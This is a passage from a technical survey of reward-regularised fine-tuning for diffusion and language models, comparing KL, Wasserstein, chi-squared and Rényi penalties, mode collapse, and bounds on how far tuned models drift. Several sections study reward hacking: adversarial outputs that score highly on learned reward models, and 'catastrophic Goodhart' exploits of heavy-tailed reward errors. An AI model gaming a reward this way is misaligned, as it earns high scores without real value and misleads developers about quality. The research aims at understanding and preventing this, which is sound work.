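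A high reward can also come from a meaningful change, however. Sinha and colleagues altered a handwritten 8 until each classifier misread it. For the classifier trained by their method, the misreadings looked reasonable to a person, apparently because its gradients pointed toward real digits of other classes. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards. It treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack and follows the gradients of a smoothed reward, without retraining the reward model. Smoothing over changes to both the images and the network weights reduced hacking the most.

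Some evidence suggests that following reward gradients invites such attacks. *MIRA* (2025) reports that gradient descent on an image generator's starting noise, with no penalty, often gives high-contrast, oversaturated pictures with high rewards. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to reward gradients are more prone to hacking than reinforcement learning, which uses only the scores. But their experiments used reinforcement learning and still produced warped objects, so avoiding gradients is not enough to prevent hacking. Reward models for text have exploitable errors too. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) attacked three leading ones, the largest with 340 billion parameters, and for each found answers that the reward model scored highly but human or model judges rated as worse. These answers were newly generated rather than slightly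 edited, so they do not show that the errors lie close to ordinary text.

### The grey background

The proximal map can produce unrealistic outputs even when the reward is not a neural network. Beyler and Bach object in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* that a proximal step roughly preserves the probability of each cluster of outputs but may push samples off the data manifold, the thin set of realistic images within the space of all pixel combinations. In their example, the brightness reward turns a digit's background grey.

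Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the reward is their average. Its gradient is the same for every pixel, so the proximal map adds 1/(784λ) to each one. The digit's strokes are already nearly white and can't get much brighter, so almost all of the change is in the background.

Thicker strokes would also raise the average, but with a much larger penalty. Raising it by 0.05 this way means changing about 39 pixels from black to white, for a squared distance of 39. Adding 0.05 to all 784 pixels has the same effect on the average for a squared distance of just under 2, because squaring penalises one large change more than many small ones with the same total.

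Beyler and Bach doubt that a better reward would easily solve the problem. They argue that reward values mean little without knowledge of the base distribution, and that brightness is a poor way to compare distant images, since even a dark image of the digit 8 is brighter than a bright image of the digit 1. They base their objection to the Wasserstein penalty on the form of the gradient rather than on an experiment, and the strength of the objection depends on the reward. If the gradient points along the set of realistic images, a short step does little harm.

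Another remedy is to change the cost, since the per-sample argument works for any transport cost, not only squared pixel distance. Sinha and colleagues, for example, set the cost to infinity for changes outside a chosen region of the image. A developer could protect the background this way, but would need to know in advance which pixels to protect. Costs built from the base model's flow are a more general attempt to penalize unrealistic changes.

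### Which rewards are tractable

Moitra and colleagues also compared how hard it is to sample from the optimum under each anchor. They assume that the base model's outputs lie in a bounded region and that an algorithm can look up the exact gradient of log pₜ at any noise level. A real diffusion model only estimates this gradient. They count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of dimensions.

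For the KL penalty, the analysis starts with linear rewards. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, showed that the gradient of log pₜ after tilting by a linear reward can be computed by evaluating the base model's gradient at a shifted input and adding a fixed vector. An ordinary diffusion sampler can then draw from the tilted distribution.

The later paper extends this to convex rewards that depend on the output only through k linear features, where k is small. A convex function lies on or above all its tangent planes. The algorithm lays a grid over the possible feature values, takes the tangent plane at each of the m grid points and sums the exponentials of these planes. Tilting by that sum gives a mixture of m linear tilts, each of which is easy to sample. The logarithm of the sum, plus 1, is at least the reward and exceeds it by at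 most 1 + log m. The algorithm can therefore correct the mixture by accepting each sample with a probability of at least 1/(em).

At λ = 1, the number of planes is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, where k is the number of features, L bounds the reward's slope and R bounds the size of the features. If LR is 5, the limit is 441 planes for two features but about 17 trillion for ten. Reducing λ has the same effect as making the reward steeper, so it requires more planes. The method doesn't extend to concave rewards, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is always convex.

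Concave rewards are easy to handle with the Wasserstein penalty. The algorithm draws a sample from the base model and maximises the reward minus the squared distance from that sample. This function has a single peak, which standard convex optimisation can find. Rewards that depend on only a few linear features are also tractable if their slope is bounded, whether they are convex, concave or neither. For each sample, the algorithm searches a grid of feature values and computes the shortest move to each, so its running time is exponential only in the number of independent features. The guarantee is weaker than the one for KL, because the KL algorithm gets close to the tilted distribution itself, while this one only guarantees a nearly optimal value of the objective.

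| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | efficient | efficient |
| Convex, few features | efficient | efficient |
| Concave, few features | can be hard | efficient |
| Concave, many features | can be hard | efficient |
| Convex, many features | can be hard | can be hard |

The contrast between the Wasserstein and KL penalties is sharpest for a rank-one quadratic reward, −a(w·x)², which falls with the square of a single linear feature. The hardness proof for KL uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let w be the list of numbers, and write a split as a list x that assigns +1 or −1 to each number, so that w·x is the difference between the two sums. The base model picks every split with equal probability, so it is trivial to sample. With a = d + 5, an even split has a reward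 of 0 and every other split has a reward of −(d + 5) or less. There are at most 2^d uneven splits, each with a weight of at most e^−(d+5) relative to an even one. If any even split exists, the tilted distribution at λ = 1 therefore produces one at least 200 times in 201. An efficient sampler for every such tilt could thus be used to solve the partition problem, and therefore every problem in the class NP, efficiently, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

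Under the Wasserstein penalty the same reward is concave, and if y can be any point in space, the proximal map has a formula:

T(x) = x − 2a(w·x)w / (λ + 2a‖w‖²)

This doesn't solve the partition problem. The numbers 3 and 1 have no even split, but with a = 7 and λ = 1 the map moves the split (1, 1) to about (−0.19, 0.60), where the two sums nearly balance. That point assigns a fraction of each number to each group, which the base model never does. If the outputs had to be valid splits, the proximal problem would be as hard as the partition problem for small enough λ. The Wasserstein problem is easier here because it allows outputs that the base model can't produce, as it does with the grey background.

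The paper on quadratic rewards notes that its hardness result relies on rewards with exponentially large coefficients. The result therefore does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the coefficients, though the paper considers such an algorithm unlikely to exist.

The Wasserstein penalty also has hard cases. Moitra and colleagues place every base sample at the centre of a cube and use a convex quadratic reward whose maxima all lie at corners. They choose the reward so that the best corners solve maximum cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Maximum cut is also NP-hard. Because the reward is convex and depends on every coordinate, neither concavity nor a small number of features makes the search easier.

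Learned rewards for images are generally neither concave nor limited to a few linear features, so the efficient cases don't cover them directly. A high penalty weight λ makes the problem easier with either anchor. Under the Wasserstein penalty, a smooth reward gives a problem with a single peak once λ exceeds the limit that Sinha and colleagues identified. Under the KL penalty, if the reward's maximum r_max is known, one can draw samples from the base model and accept each with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/λ). This rejects few samples when λ is large compared with the range of rewards. But a high λ also keeps the optimum close to the base model, so the reward rises only a little.

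## Mode-seeking, mode-covering and mass-moving behaviour

A mode is a peak of a distribution or, more loosely, a cluster of similar outputs. Papers on fine-tuning often blame lost variety on the "mode-seeking" reverse KL divergence and recommend the "mode-covering" forward KL instead. These terms describe how a model fits a target distribution that it is too simple to match. The tilted distribution still produces outputs from every mode of the base model, but it changes how common each mode is and can shift and narrow its peak, so neither term describes it. Neither term suits the Wasserstein penalty either, because it moves individual outputs.

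### Fitting a model that is too simple

Fitting a single normal distribution to a target with two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −2 and 2 and each with standard deviation 0.7, gives different results under forward and reverse KL. The forward KL, which averages over the target, is smallest when the normal has the target's mean and variance. That fit covers both peaks, but it is highest at 0, where the target has very little probability. The reverse KL, which averages over the fitted model, is smallest when the normal sits almost exactly on one of the peaks.

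| Fitted normal | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.7 | 0.69 | 7.5 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

*Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) describes the same contrast for a small language model that learns from a larger one. *TMPO* (2026), on diffusion models, makes the stronger claim that a model can collapse to a single mode without penalty under the reverse KL. But the 0.69 in the first row is a penalty for this collapse. If a model keeps only a region with share w of the target's probability, in the target's own proportions, its reverse KL is log(1/w), which is log 2 (0.69) for half the target and 2.3 for a tenth. This penalty is finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

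The contrast depends on the single normal being too simple to fit both peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the fit with a model that has a free probability for every outcome, and both divergences then recovered both peaks. Large language models are closer to this flexible case, but flexibility does not guarantee that every mode is kept. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) found that reverse-KL training on mixtures of normals can lose modes the model is able to represent. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" can also mislead about forgetting. In simulations with an old task and a new one, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reverse KL forgot more than forward KL when the starting model had one mode, but less when it had several.

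### Regional odds in the tilted distribution

The share of a whole region A under the tilted distribution is its base share times the average of exp(r/λ) inside it, divided by Z. For two regions A and B, Z cancels:

log(q\*(A)/q\*(B)) = log(p(A)/p(B)) + log E_p[exp(r/λ) | A] − log E_p[exp(r/λ) | B]

The log-odds therefore change by the difference between the regions' log-average exp(r/λ).

An average of exponentials depends heavily on the best outputs in a region, so the tilt can change the probabilities of two regions by different factors even when their mean rewards are equal. If the rewards in a region are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the log of this average is m/λ + σ²/(2λ²). Suppose portraits and landscapes have the same mean reward, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for portraits and close to zero for landscapes. The tilt then multiplies the odds in favour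 of portraits by 1.6 at λ = 0.1 and by about 270,000 at λ = 0.02.

As λ approaches zero, the optimum shrinks onto the output with the highest reward if there is only one, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) points out for image generators. If many outputs tie for the highest reward, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to those outputs. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. It produces only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. If the base model is right a tenth of the time, the filtered model's KL divergence from it is only log 10, or 2.3 nats.

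### The mode-collapse argument

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model that loses diversity has often correctly solved the problem its developers set. They call a solution multimodal only if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. The ratio formula implies that the tilted distribution can fail this test in two common settings. One is a low λ, which magnifies small differences in reward. The other is equal rewards, which leave rare correct answers as unlikely relative to common ones as they were in the pretrained model.

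*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* used the same formula to conclude that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The conclusions differ because that paper counts a mode as lost only when its probability is zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues count it as lost when its probability is low. Their argument is also weaker for equal rewards than the title "Designed to Mode Collapse" suggests, since the optimum then preserves an existing imbalance between correct answers rather than creating one. In the first version of their paper, they called the optima in these settings "unimodal", but in the conference version they write that the mass tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

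Switching the anchor to the forward KL does not remove the problem. When the highest reward is within the base model's reach, the optimum becomes

q(x) = λp(x)/(Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their base ratio. In the earlier example of outputs A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0, the forward penalty gives a 71/29 split at λ = 1, compared with 73/27 under the reverse penalty. At λ = 0.1, B keeps 4.8 per cent under the forward penalty and only 0.005 per cent under the reverse one. That looks like better coverage, but the expected reward is also lower. With just two outputs, any two distributions with the same expected reward are identical, so raising λ to about 0.33 makes the reverse penalty give the same result. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, in general, training with a forward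 KL anchor does not amount to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering modes need not apply.

Their own remedy changes the reward. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) picks z, the output most likely under the base model among those with rewards above a threshold. It then replaces the reward of every other output x above the threshold with

r(z) + λ(log p(z) − log p(x))

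Substituting this into the tilt cancels p(x), so all the good outputs become equally likely. The method effectively relaxes the anchor for high-reward outputs. It therefore relies on the reward most for unusual outputs with high scores, where a reward model's errors would do the most harm.

The experiments support MARA more clearly on some measures of diversity than on others. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on chat prompts and estimated how many distinct ideas appeared in ten answers. The average was 4.01 for the base model and 3.96 for the standard algorithm, GRPO. MARA averaged 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25. MARA showed no gain over GRPO on a measure based on the meaning of the answers. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the existing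 method, but they covered slightly fewer structural families.

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either answer earned the same reward if the format was right. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, while many runs with MARA gave the two answers nearly equally often. Most of the ordinary runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the base model, which implies that some settled on 2. The tilted distribution can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because when two answers have equal rewards, it never makes the one less likely under the base model the more likely one.

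### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the way training raises expected reward. They study a model with one adjustable score per answer and no sampling error. If q_i is the current probability of answer i and a_i its reward minus the current average reward, then

rate of change of log(q_i/q_j) = q_i a_i − q_j a_j

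Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the model is wrong the other half of the time. Both correct answers have a = 0.5, so the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.05 even though their rewards are equal. Solving the equations shows that the ratio between the two answers rises from 1.5 to 2.25 when the model is 90 per cent accurate, and to about 4.8 at 99 per cent. It keeps growing without limit, but more and more slowly, because a shrinks along with the error rate.

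Sinha, Elango and Liu argue that a KL penalty merely opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. In their idealised model, an exact KL penalty makes the tilted distribution the only stable outcome. However, the correction to each answer is also multiplied by the answer's probability q_i, so an answer that has become rare recovers slowly. Their alternative divides each reward by how often its answer appears in the current batch. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good goals, GRPO concentrated on one goal, while the modified version reached all of them. On a four-dimensional grid, the modification reduced the error only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

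Dymetman separates the effect of training from that of a limited model. His example has sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. About 35 per cent of the base model's sequences are correct. He trained a simpler model that chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third. The easiest way for this model to produce correct sequences is to repeat one token. At λ = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at λ = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. This concentration is mode-seeking in the original sense, with the tilted distribution as the target.

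Dymetman also trained a more flexible model that could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed at low λ when training started from the base model. Starting from a solution at a moderate λ greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depended on the starting point as well as the objective.

Measurements on larger models show the same loss of variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with many correct solutions and a program that identifies which one a model has found. They measured how often two correct answers to the same problem differ, and found that reinforcement learning made this less frequent for Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one set of 128 Python problems, the base model solved 73 in more than one way, but after training with one algorithm it solved as few as 22 in more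 than one way. Like Sinha, Elango and Liu, d'Aliberti and colleagues conclude that the training dynamics produce the concentration, and that right-or-wrong rewards do not themselves favour it.

Other researchers still blame the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse of reasoning models to the reverse KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has neglected other divergences as a way to prevent it. A different divergence can help even if the reverse KL is not the root cause, because it changes which errors an imperfect model makes. But covering more modes lowers precision. In Dymetman's example, the simple model that best fits the filtered model by forward KL is right only 39 per cent of the time, hardly better than the base model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) therefore uses α-divergences, a family that runs between the two KL directions,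 to choose how much precision to give up for coverage.

### One example under both penalties

The difference between reweighting modes and moving them is easiest to see in the exact optima, where neither a limited model nor training gets in the way. Moitra and colleagues compare the two penalties on the two-peaked example introduced earlier, with base distribution

p = ½N(−2, 0.7²) + ½N(2, 0.7²)

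and reward r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)². They use λ = 1 for KL and 0.15 for W2², which is λ = 0.3 with the factor of ½ used here.

Under the KL penalty, tilting a normal by a quadratic reward gives another normal. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) states the result for mixtures with any number of peaks. A peak with mean m and variance s² moves to mean (mτ² + 2s²)/(s² + τ²) and variance s²τ²/(s² + τ²), where τ² = λ/0.3 = 3.33. The left peak moves from −2 to −1.49, the right one stays at 2, and both standard deviations fall to 0.65.

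The peaks' shares follow from the formula for regional odds. The average of exp(r) is 0.115 over the left peak and 0.934 over the right one, which is 8.1 times as large, so a 50/50 split becomes 11/89.

Under the Wasserstein penalty, the proximal map sends x to the y with the highest value of −0.15(y − 2)² − 0.15(y − x)². The two terms have equal weight, so y is halfway between x and 2:

T(x) = 1 + x/2

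Every sample moves halfway to 2. The left peak moves to 0, both standard deviations halve to 0.35, and each peak keeps its 50 per cent share.

| | Base model | KL optimum | Wasserstein optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left peak | 50% at −2 | 11% at −1.49 | 50% at 0 |
| Right peak | 50% at 2 | 89% at 2 | 50% at 2 |
| Outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 42% |
| Expected reward | −1.27 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
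| Reverse KL from the base | 0 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| W2² from the base | 0 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

The two results earn similar rewards, and each is closer to the base model by its own measure. The KL optimum has a KL divergence equal to the expected reward minus log Z, or −0.264 + 0.645 = 0.38. The Wasserstein optimum has a KL divergence of 1.7, about 1.5 of which comes from the peak at 0, where the base density is about a thirtieth of its height at 2.

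In one dimension, the optimal coupling pairs the samples of the two distributions in order, from lowest to highest. For the KL optimum, this pairing moves 39 per cent of the samples across the gap, an average distance of about 3.1. These samples contribute 3.9 of the total W2² of 4.3. For the Wasserstein optimum, each sample moves half its distance to 2. The base model's average squared distance from 2 is 8.49, so W2² is a quarter of that, or about 2.12.

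The small difference in reward doesn't explain these gaps. Lowering the Wasserstein λ to about 0.25 makes the two expected rewards equal, at −0.26. The Wasserstein optimum then has a W2² of 2.5 and a KL divergence of about 1.8, so the ranking under each measure stays the same.

With the KL penalty at λ = 1, reward minus penalty is −0.65 for the KL optimum, −1.27 for the unchanged base model and −2.0 for the Wasserstein optimum, so transporting the samples scores worse than not fine-tuning at all. The KL optimum, however, still beats the base model under the Wasserstein penalty, where it scores −0.91 and the Wasserstein optimum scores −0.64.

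If the two peaks were two kinds of picture, the KL optimum would make one kind rare, and the Wasserstein optimum would replace it with something halfway between them. Equal shares don't guarantee variety either. At λ = 0.03, the Wasserstein optimum still has two peaks, each with half the probability, but they are only 0.36 apart, compared with 4 in the base model.

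## What a small KL or a small Wasserstein distance guarantees

Real training seldom reaches either optimum, but a developer can often estimate how far a fine-tuned model has moved from its base. That distance alone supports some conclusions, regardless of the training method or how wrong the reward is. A small reverse KL limits changes in how often any given kind of output occurs, while a small Wasserstein distance limits changes in the average of any quantity that varies smoothly across outputs.

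### Bounded quantities

The KL guarantees all come from one inequality. At λ = 1, the highest possible value of reward minus reverse KL is log Z, so for any function F and any distribution q

E_q[F] ≤ KL(q‖p) + log E_p[exp(F)]

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states it in this form. To bound the change in a quantity f whose values span a range R, set F to t(f − E_p[f]) for some positive number t. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, caps the last term at t²R²/8. Dividing by t and choosing the best t gives Pinsker's inequality:

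|E_q[f] − E_p[f]| ≤ R √(KL(q‖p)/2)

If f is 1 when a model refuses a request and 0 otherwise, R is 1. A KL of 0.02 nats then means that the refusal rate has changed by at most 10 percentage points. This bound is nearly exact, since a change from 50% to 60% has a KL of about 0.02. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, which is useless because no rate can change by more than that.

Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any yes-or-no property of the outputs can change, including properties nobody thought to test. But the limit holds only for the distribution on which the KL was measured. Developers of language models usually report the KL averaged over prompts, and an average of 0.02 nats allows a KL of 2 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

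### Rare events

Pinsker's inequality is too coarse for rare harms, because a limit of 10 percentage points means little for something that the base model does once in a million outputs. A different F works better. Let A be the set of harmful outputs, and set F to log(1/p(A)) on A and to zero elsewhere. Then E_q[F] is q(A) log(1/p(A)), and E_p[exp(F)] is 2 − p(A), which is less than 2. This gives

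q(A) ≤ (KL(q‖p) + log 2) / log(1/p(A))

For an event A with a base probability of one in a million, the limit on q(A) at 1 nat is about 12 per cent. The exact maximum is slightly lower. It is the largest q(A) that the KL allows when "in A" and "not in A" are treated as the only two outcomes.

| Base probability of the event | Highest probability at 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
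| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

A KL of one nat can make a one-in-a-million event about 95,000 times as likely. A much rarer event is only slightly safer, because the limit on its new probability depends only on the logarithm of its base probability. Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in a thousand requires a KL under 0.006 nats.

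A model reaches these maxima only if all of its KL comes from changing the probability of the event. Picking the best of four answers has a KL of at most 0.64 nats, but it can't make any event more than four times as likely. Knowing how a model was optimised can therefore give a much tighter guarantee than knowing its KL.

The forward KL has no such bound. If the base model almost never produces A, raising q(A) to x gives a forward KL of about log(1/(1 − x)), however rare A was. A forward KL of one nat therefore allows q(A) to reach 63 per cent. The forward KL instead penalises losing the base model's existing behaviour. The reverse KL penalises this only weakly, since dropping a behaviour that makes up a tenth of the outputs adds only 0.11 nats.

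### Smooth quantities and safety margins

If a quantity has a slope of at most L, its average changes by at most L times W2 (Gao and Kleywegt). For example, the brightness of a 784-pixel digit, averaged over its pixels, has a slope of 1/28, so its average over digits changes by at most 0.036 when W2 is 1. Unlike Pinsker's inequality, this bound also applies to quantities with no upper limit.

A yes-or-no property has no such slope because it jumps at a boundary. If every base output lies just outside a forbidden set, a tiny shift can move them all inside, which raises the set's probability from 0 to 1 while W2 stays close to zero. A small W2 alone therefore does not bound that probability.

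A bound does exist if the base model keeps its distance. For any margin m,

q(A) ≤ p(outputs within m of A) + W2²/m²

A sample can end up in A only if it started within distance m of A or moved further than m. Since W2² is the average squared distance moved, at most a fraction W2²/m² of samples can have moved that far. If the base model's samples are almost never within one unit of A and W2 is 0.1, the fine-tuned model's samples land in A at most about 1 per cent of the time.

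Whether such a margin exists depends on the set and the distance. Turning an ordinary photograph into a recognisable picture of something else requires large changes to many pixels, but crossing a learned classifier's boundary may require almost no change, as adversarial examples show.

### From KL to transport

For some base models, a small KL implies a small transport cost as well. If the base distribution is normal with variance s², Talagrand's inequality is

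W2(q, p)² ≤ 2s² KL(q‖p)

Shifting the whole distribution by m gives equality, since W2² is m² and the KL is m²/(2s²). In several dimensions, s² is the largest variance in any direction. The inequality also holds for other distributions with a different constant C in place of s². One sufficient condition is that −log p curves upward everywhere at a rate of at least 1/C, which rules out a second peak.

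The constant C in a bound of the form W2² ≤ C·KL is huge when the base model's distribution has well-separated peaks. In the extreme case, the model has only two outputs, equally likely and a distance d apart. Moving a small probability δ from one to the other gives a KL of about 2δ² and a W2² of δd². The ratio of W2² to KL grows without limit as δ shrinks, so no finite C satisfies the bound.

If the peaks overlap slightly, a finite constant C exists, but it rises steeply with the distance between them. In the two-peaked example with peaks at −2 and 2, comparing W2² and KL for a tiny reweighting shows that C is at least 24, compared with 0.49 for either peak alone. With peaks at −4 and 4, C would be over two million.

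An image generator's outputs form many separated clusters, so a small KL on its own guarantees little about how far its pictures have moved. Whatever the base model, a small Wasserstein distance does not bound the KL, because a very small shift can make the KL infinite.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The rare-event bound limits how often a fine-tuned model exploits a flaw in the reward, but not how much reward each exploit yields. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where that amount can be enormous. They write the learned reward as the true value of an output plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty limits the error.

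Whether a small KL divergence limits the average reward depends on the tails of the base model's reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any budget ε > 0 there is a distribution with an average reward above M and a reverse KL from the base model below ε.

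Their construction raises the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, keeping relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. Outputs above the threshold have reward greater than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL is roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the base probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases.

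Suppose P is 1/t³ and c is 10. With a threshold t of 1,000, outputs above the threshold go from a combined probability of one in a billion under the base model to 1 per cent, and the KL is 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the outputs above it end up with a probability of one in 100,000, and the KL is 0.0003. The average reward rises by more than 10 in both cases.

Such a model behaves like the base model nearly all the time. If true value is light-tailed, the model's average value stays close to the base model's as the KL approaches zero, so the huge gain in reward comes with almost no gain in value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The tilted distribution can't be used here, because Z is infinite for every λ and the objective has no maximum.

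The theorem shows that bad distributions exist within any KL budget, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find them. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, because once a model's exploits earn extreme rewards, making them more extreme raises average reward more than improving its ordinary answers does.

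A light-tailed error is harmless if it is independent of true value under the base model. The tilt exp((value + error)/λ) then factors into exp(value/λ), which is the tilt a perfect reward would give, and exp(error/λ). True value therefore has the same distribution as under a perfect reward, and the error only adds to the KL.

It matters here whether the error is independent of the true value. In one of the paper's counterexamples, true values are normally distributed and the error averages zero at every true value, but only mediocre outputs have any error. The highest scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and selecting for a high score brings the average true value back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

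Their measurements suggest that current reward models fall within the theorem's safe case. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with one of them. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

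### Chi-squared anchors

An anchor can contain heavy tails if it penalises large probability ratios more severely. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability:

χ²(q‖p) = E_p[(q(x)/p(x) − 1)²]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the base model and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. This holds for heavy-tailed rewards too, as long as σ is finite. In the construction above, raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million cuts the KL by a factor of about 500 but raises the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to 100 million.

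The same bound applies to rare events. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to only about 0.1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent at 1 nat of KL. The chi-squared bound also limits desirable changes. Taking a model from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it every time requires 6.9 nats of KL, but a chi-squared divergence of 999.

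*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) connects the chi-squared divergence to reward model training. A reward model trained on comparisons of base-model outputs is accurate on average for such outputs. Its average error under the fine-tuned model is then at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error under the base model, up to the constants in the paper's definitions. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and χ² is 99, the average error under the fine-tuned model could reach 1.

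The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to combining chi-squared and KL penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the optimal model under a KL penalty can make an output up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 11 times, up to a constant factor.

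Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also has two rare answers, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare answer is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, like all the remaining answers. The data may well contain neither rare answer, and the learned reward may then swap their values.

For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.072, the KL optimum gives the worthless rare answer about half the time, and the mixed optimum gives it 0.4 per cent of the time. Doubling λ greatly reduces the problem in this example. The best KL optimum puts about 6 per cent of its probability on worthless answers, compared with 1 per cent for the mixed penalty at the original λ. Huang and colleagues also give a more complicated example in which DPO fails at every value of λ.

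Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee about true reward instead of error. Let ρ be the correlation between learned and true reward under the base model, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward. If the fine-tuned model produces only outputs that the base model can, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

If the correlation ρ between the learned and true rewards is 0.8 and the learned reward has risen by one standard deviation at a χ² of 1, the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. If the same gain took a χ² above 2.8, the bound no longer guarantees that the true reward has risen at all.

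Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The base model scored 16.37, and training without an anchor lowered the score to 9.16. With the best penalty weight for each, the score was 16.94 with the chi-squared anchor and 16.81 with the KL anchor. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL anchor, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using an anchor than for choosing chi-squared over KL.

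In their other environments, the choice of which distributions to compare mattered more. On a simulated task of giving insulin to diabetic patients, policies trained with a penalty on the choice of action in each situation did no better than the base policy. Policies trained with a penalty on the situations they reached and the actions they took there improved on it by about a third, with either divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

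In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order α. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and higher orders put more weight on the largest probability ratios. They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed budget keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Their bound doesn't shrink to zero as the budget does, so it rules out unlimited reward inflation but not moderate inflation.

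Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. They then trained a small language model against it and tracked how a stronger reward model scored the outputs. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed, while with penalties of orders 2 to 10 they generally rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared when they trained a model to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences.

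All these runs used λ = 1. A higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL for the same pair of models, so the higher orders were also stronger penalties, which may explain part of their advantage.

Anchoring to a pretrained model does not correct the learned reward's mistakes about ordinary outputs. *GARDO* points out that when two images are equally likely under the pretrained model, the KL optimum ranks them by the learned reward alone, even when that reward is wrong.

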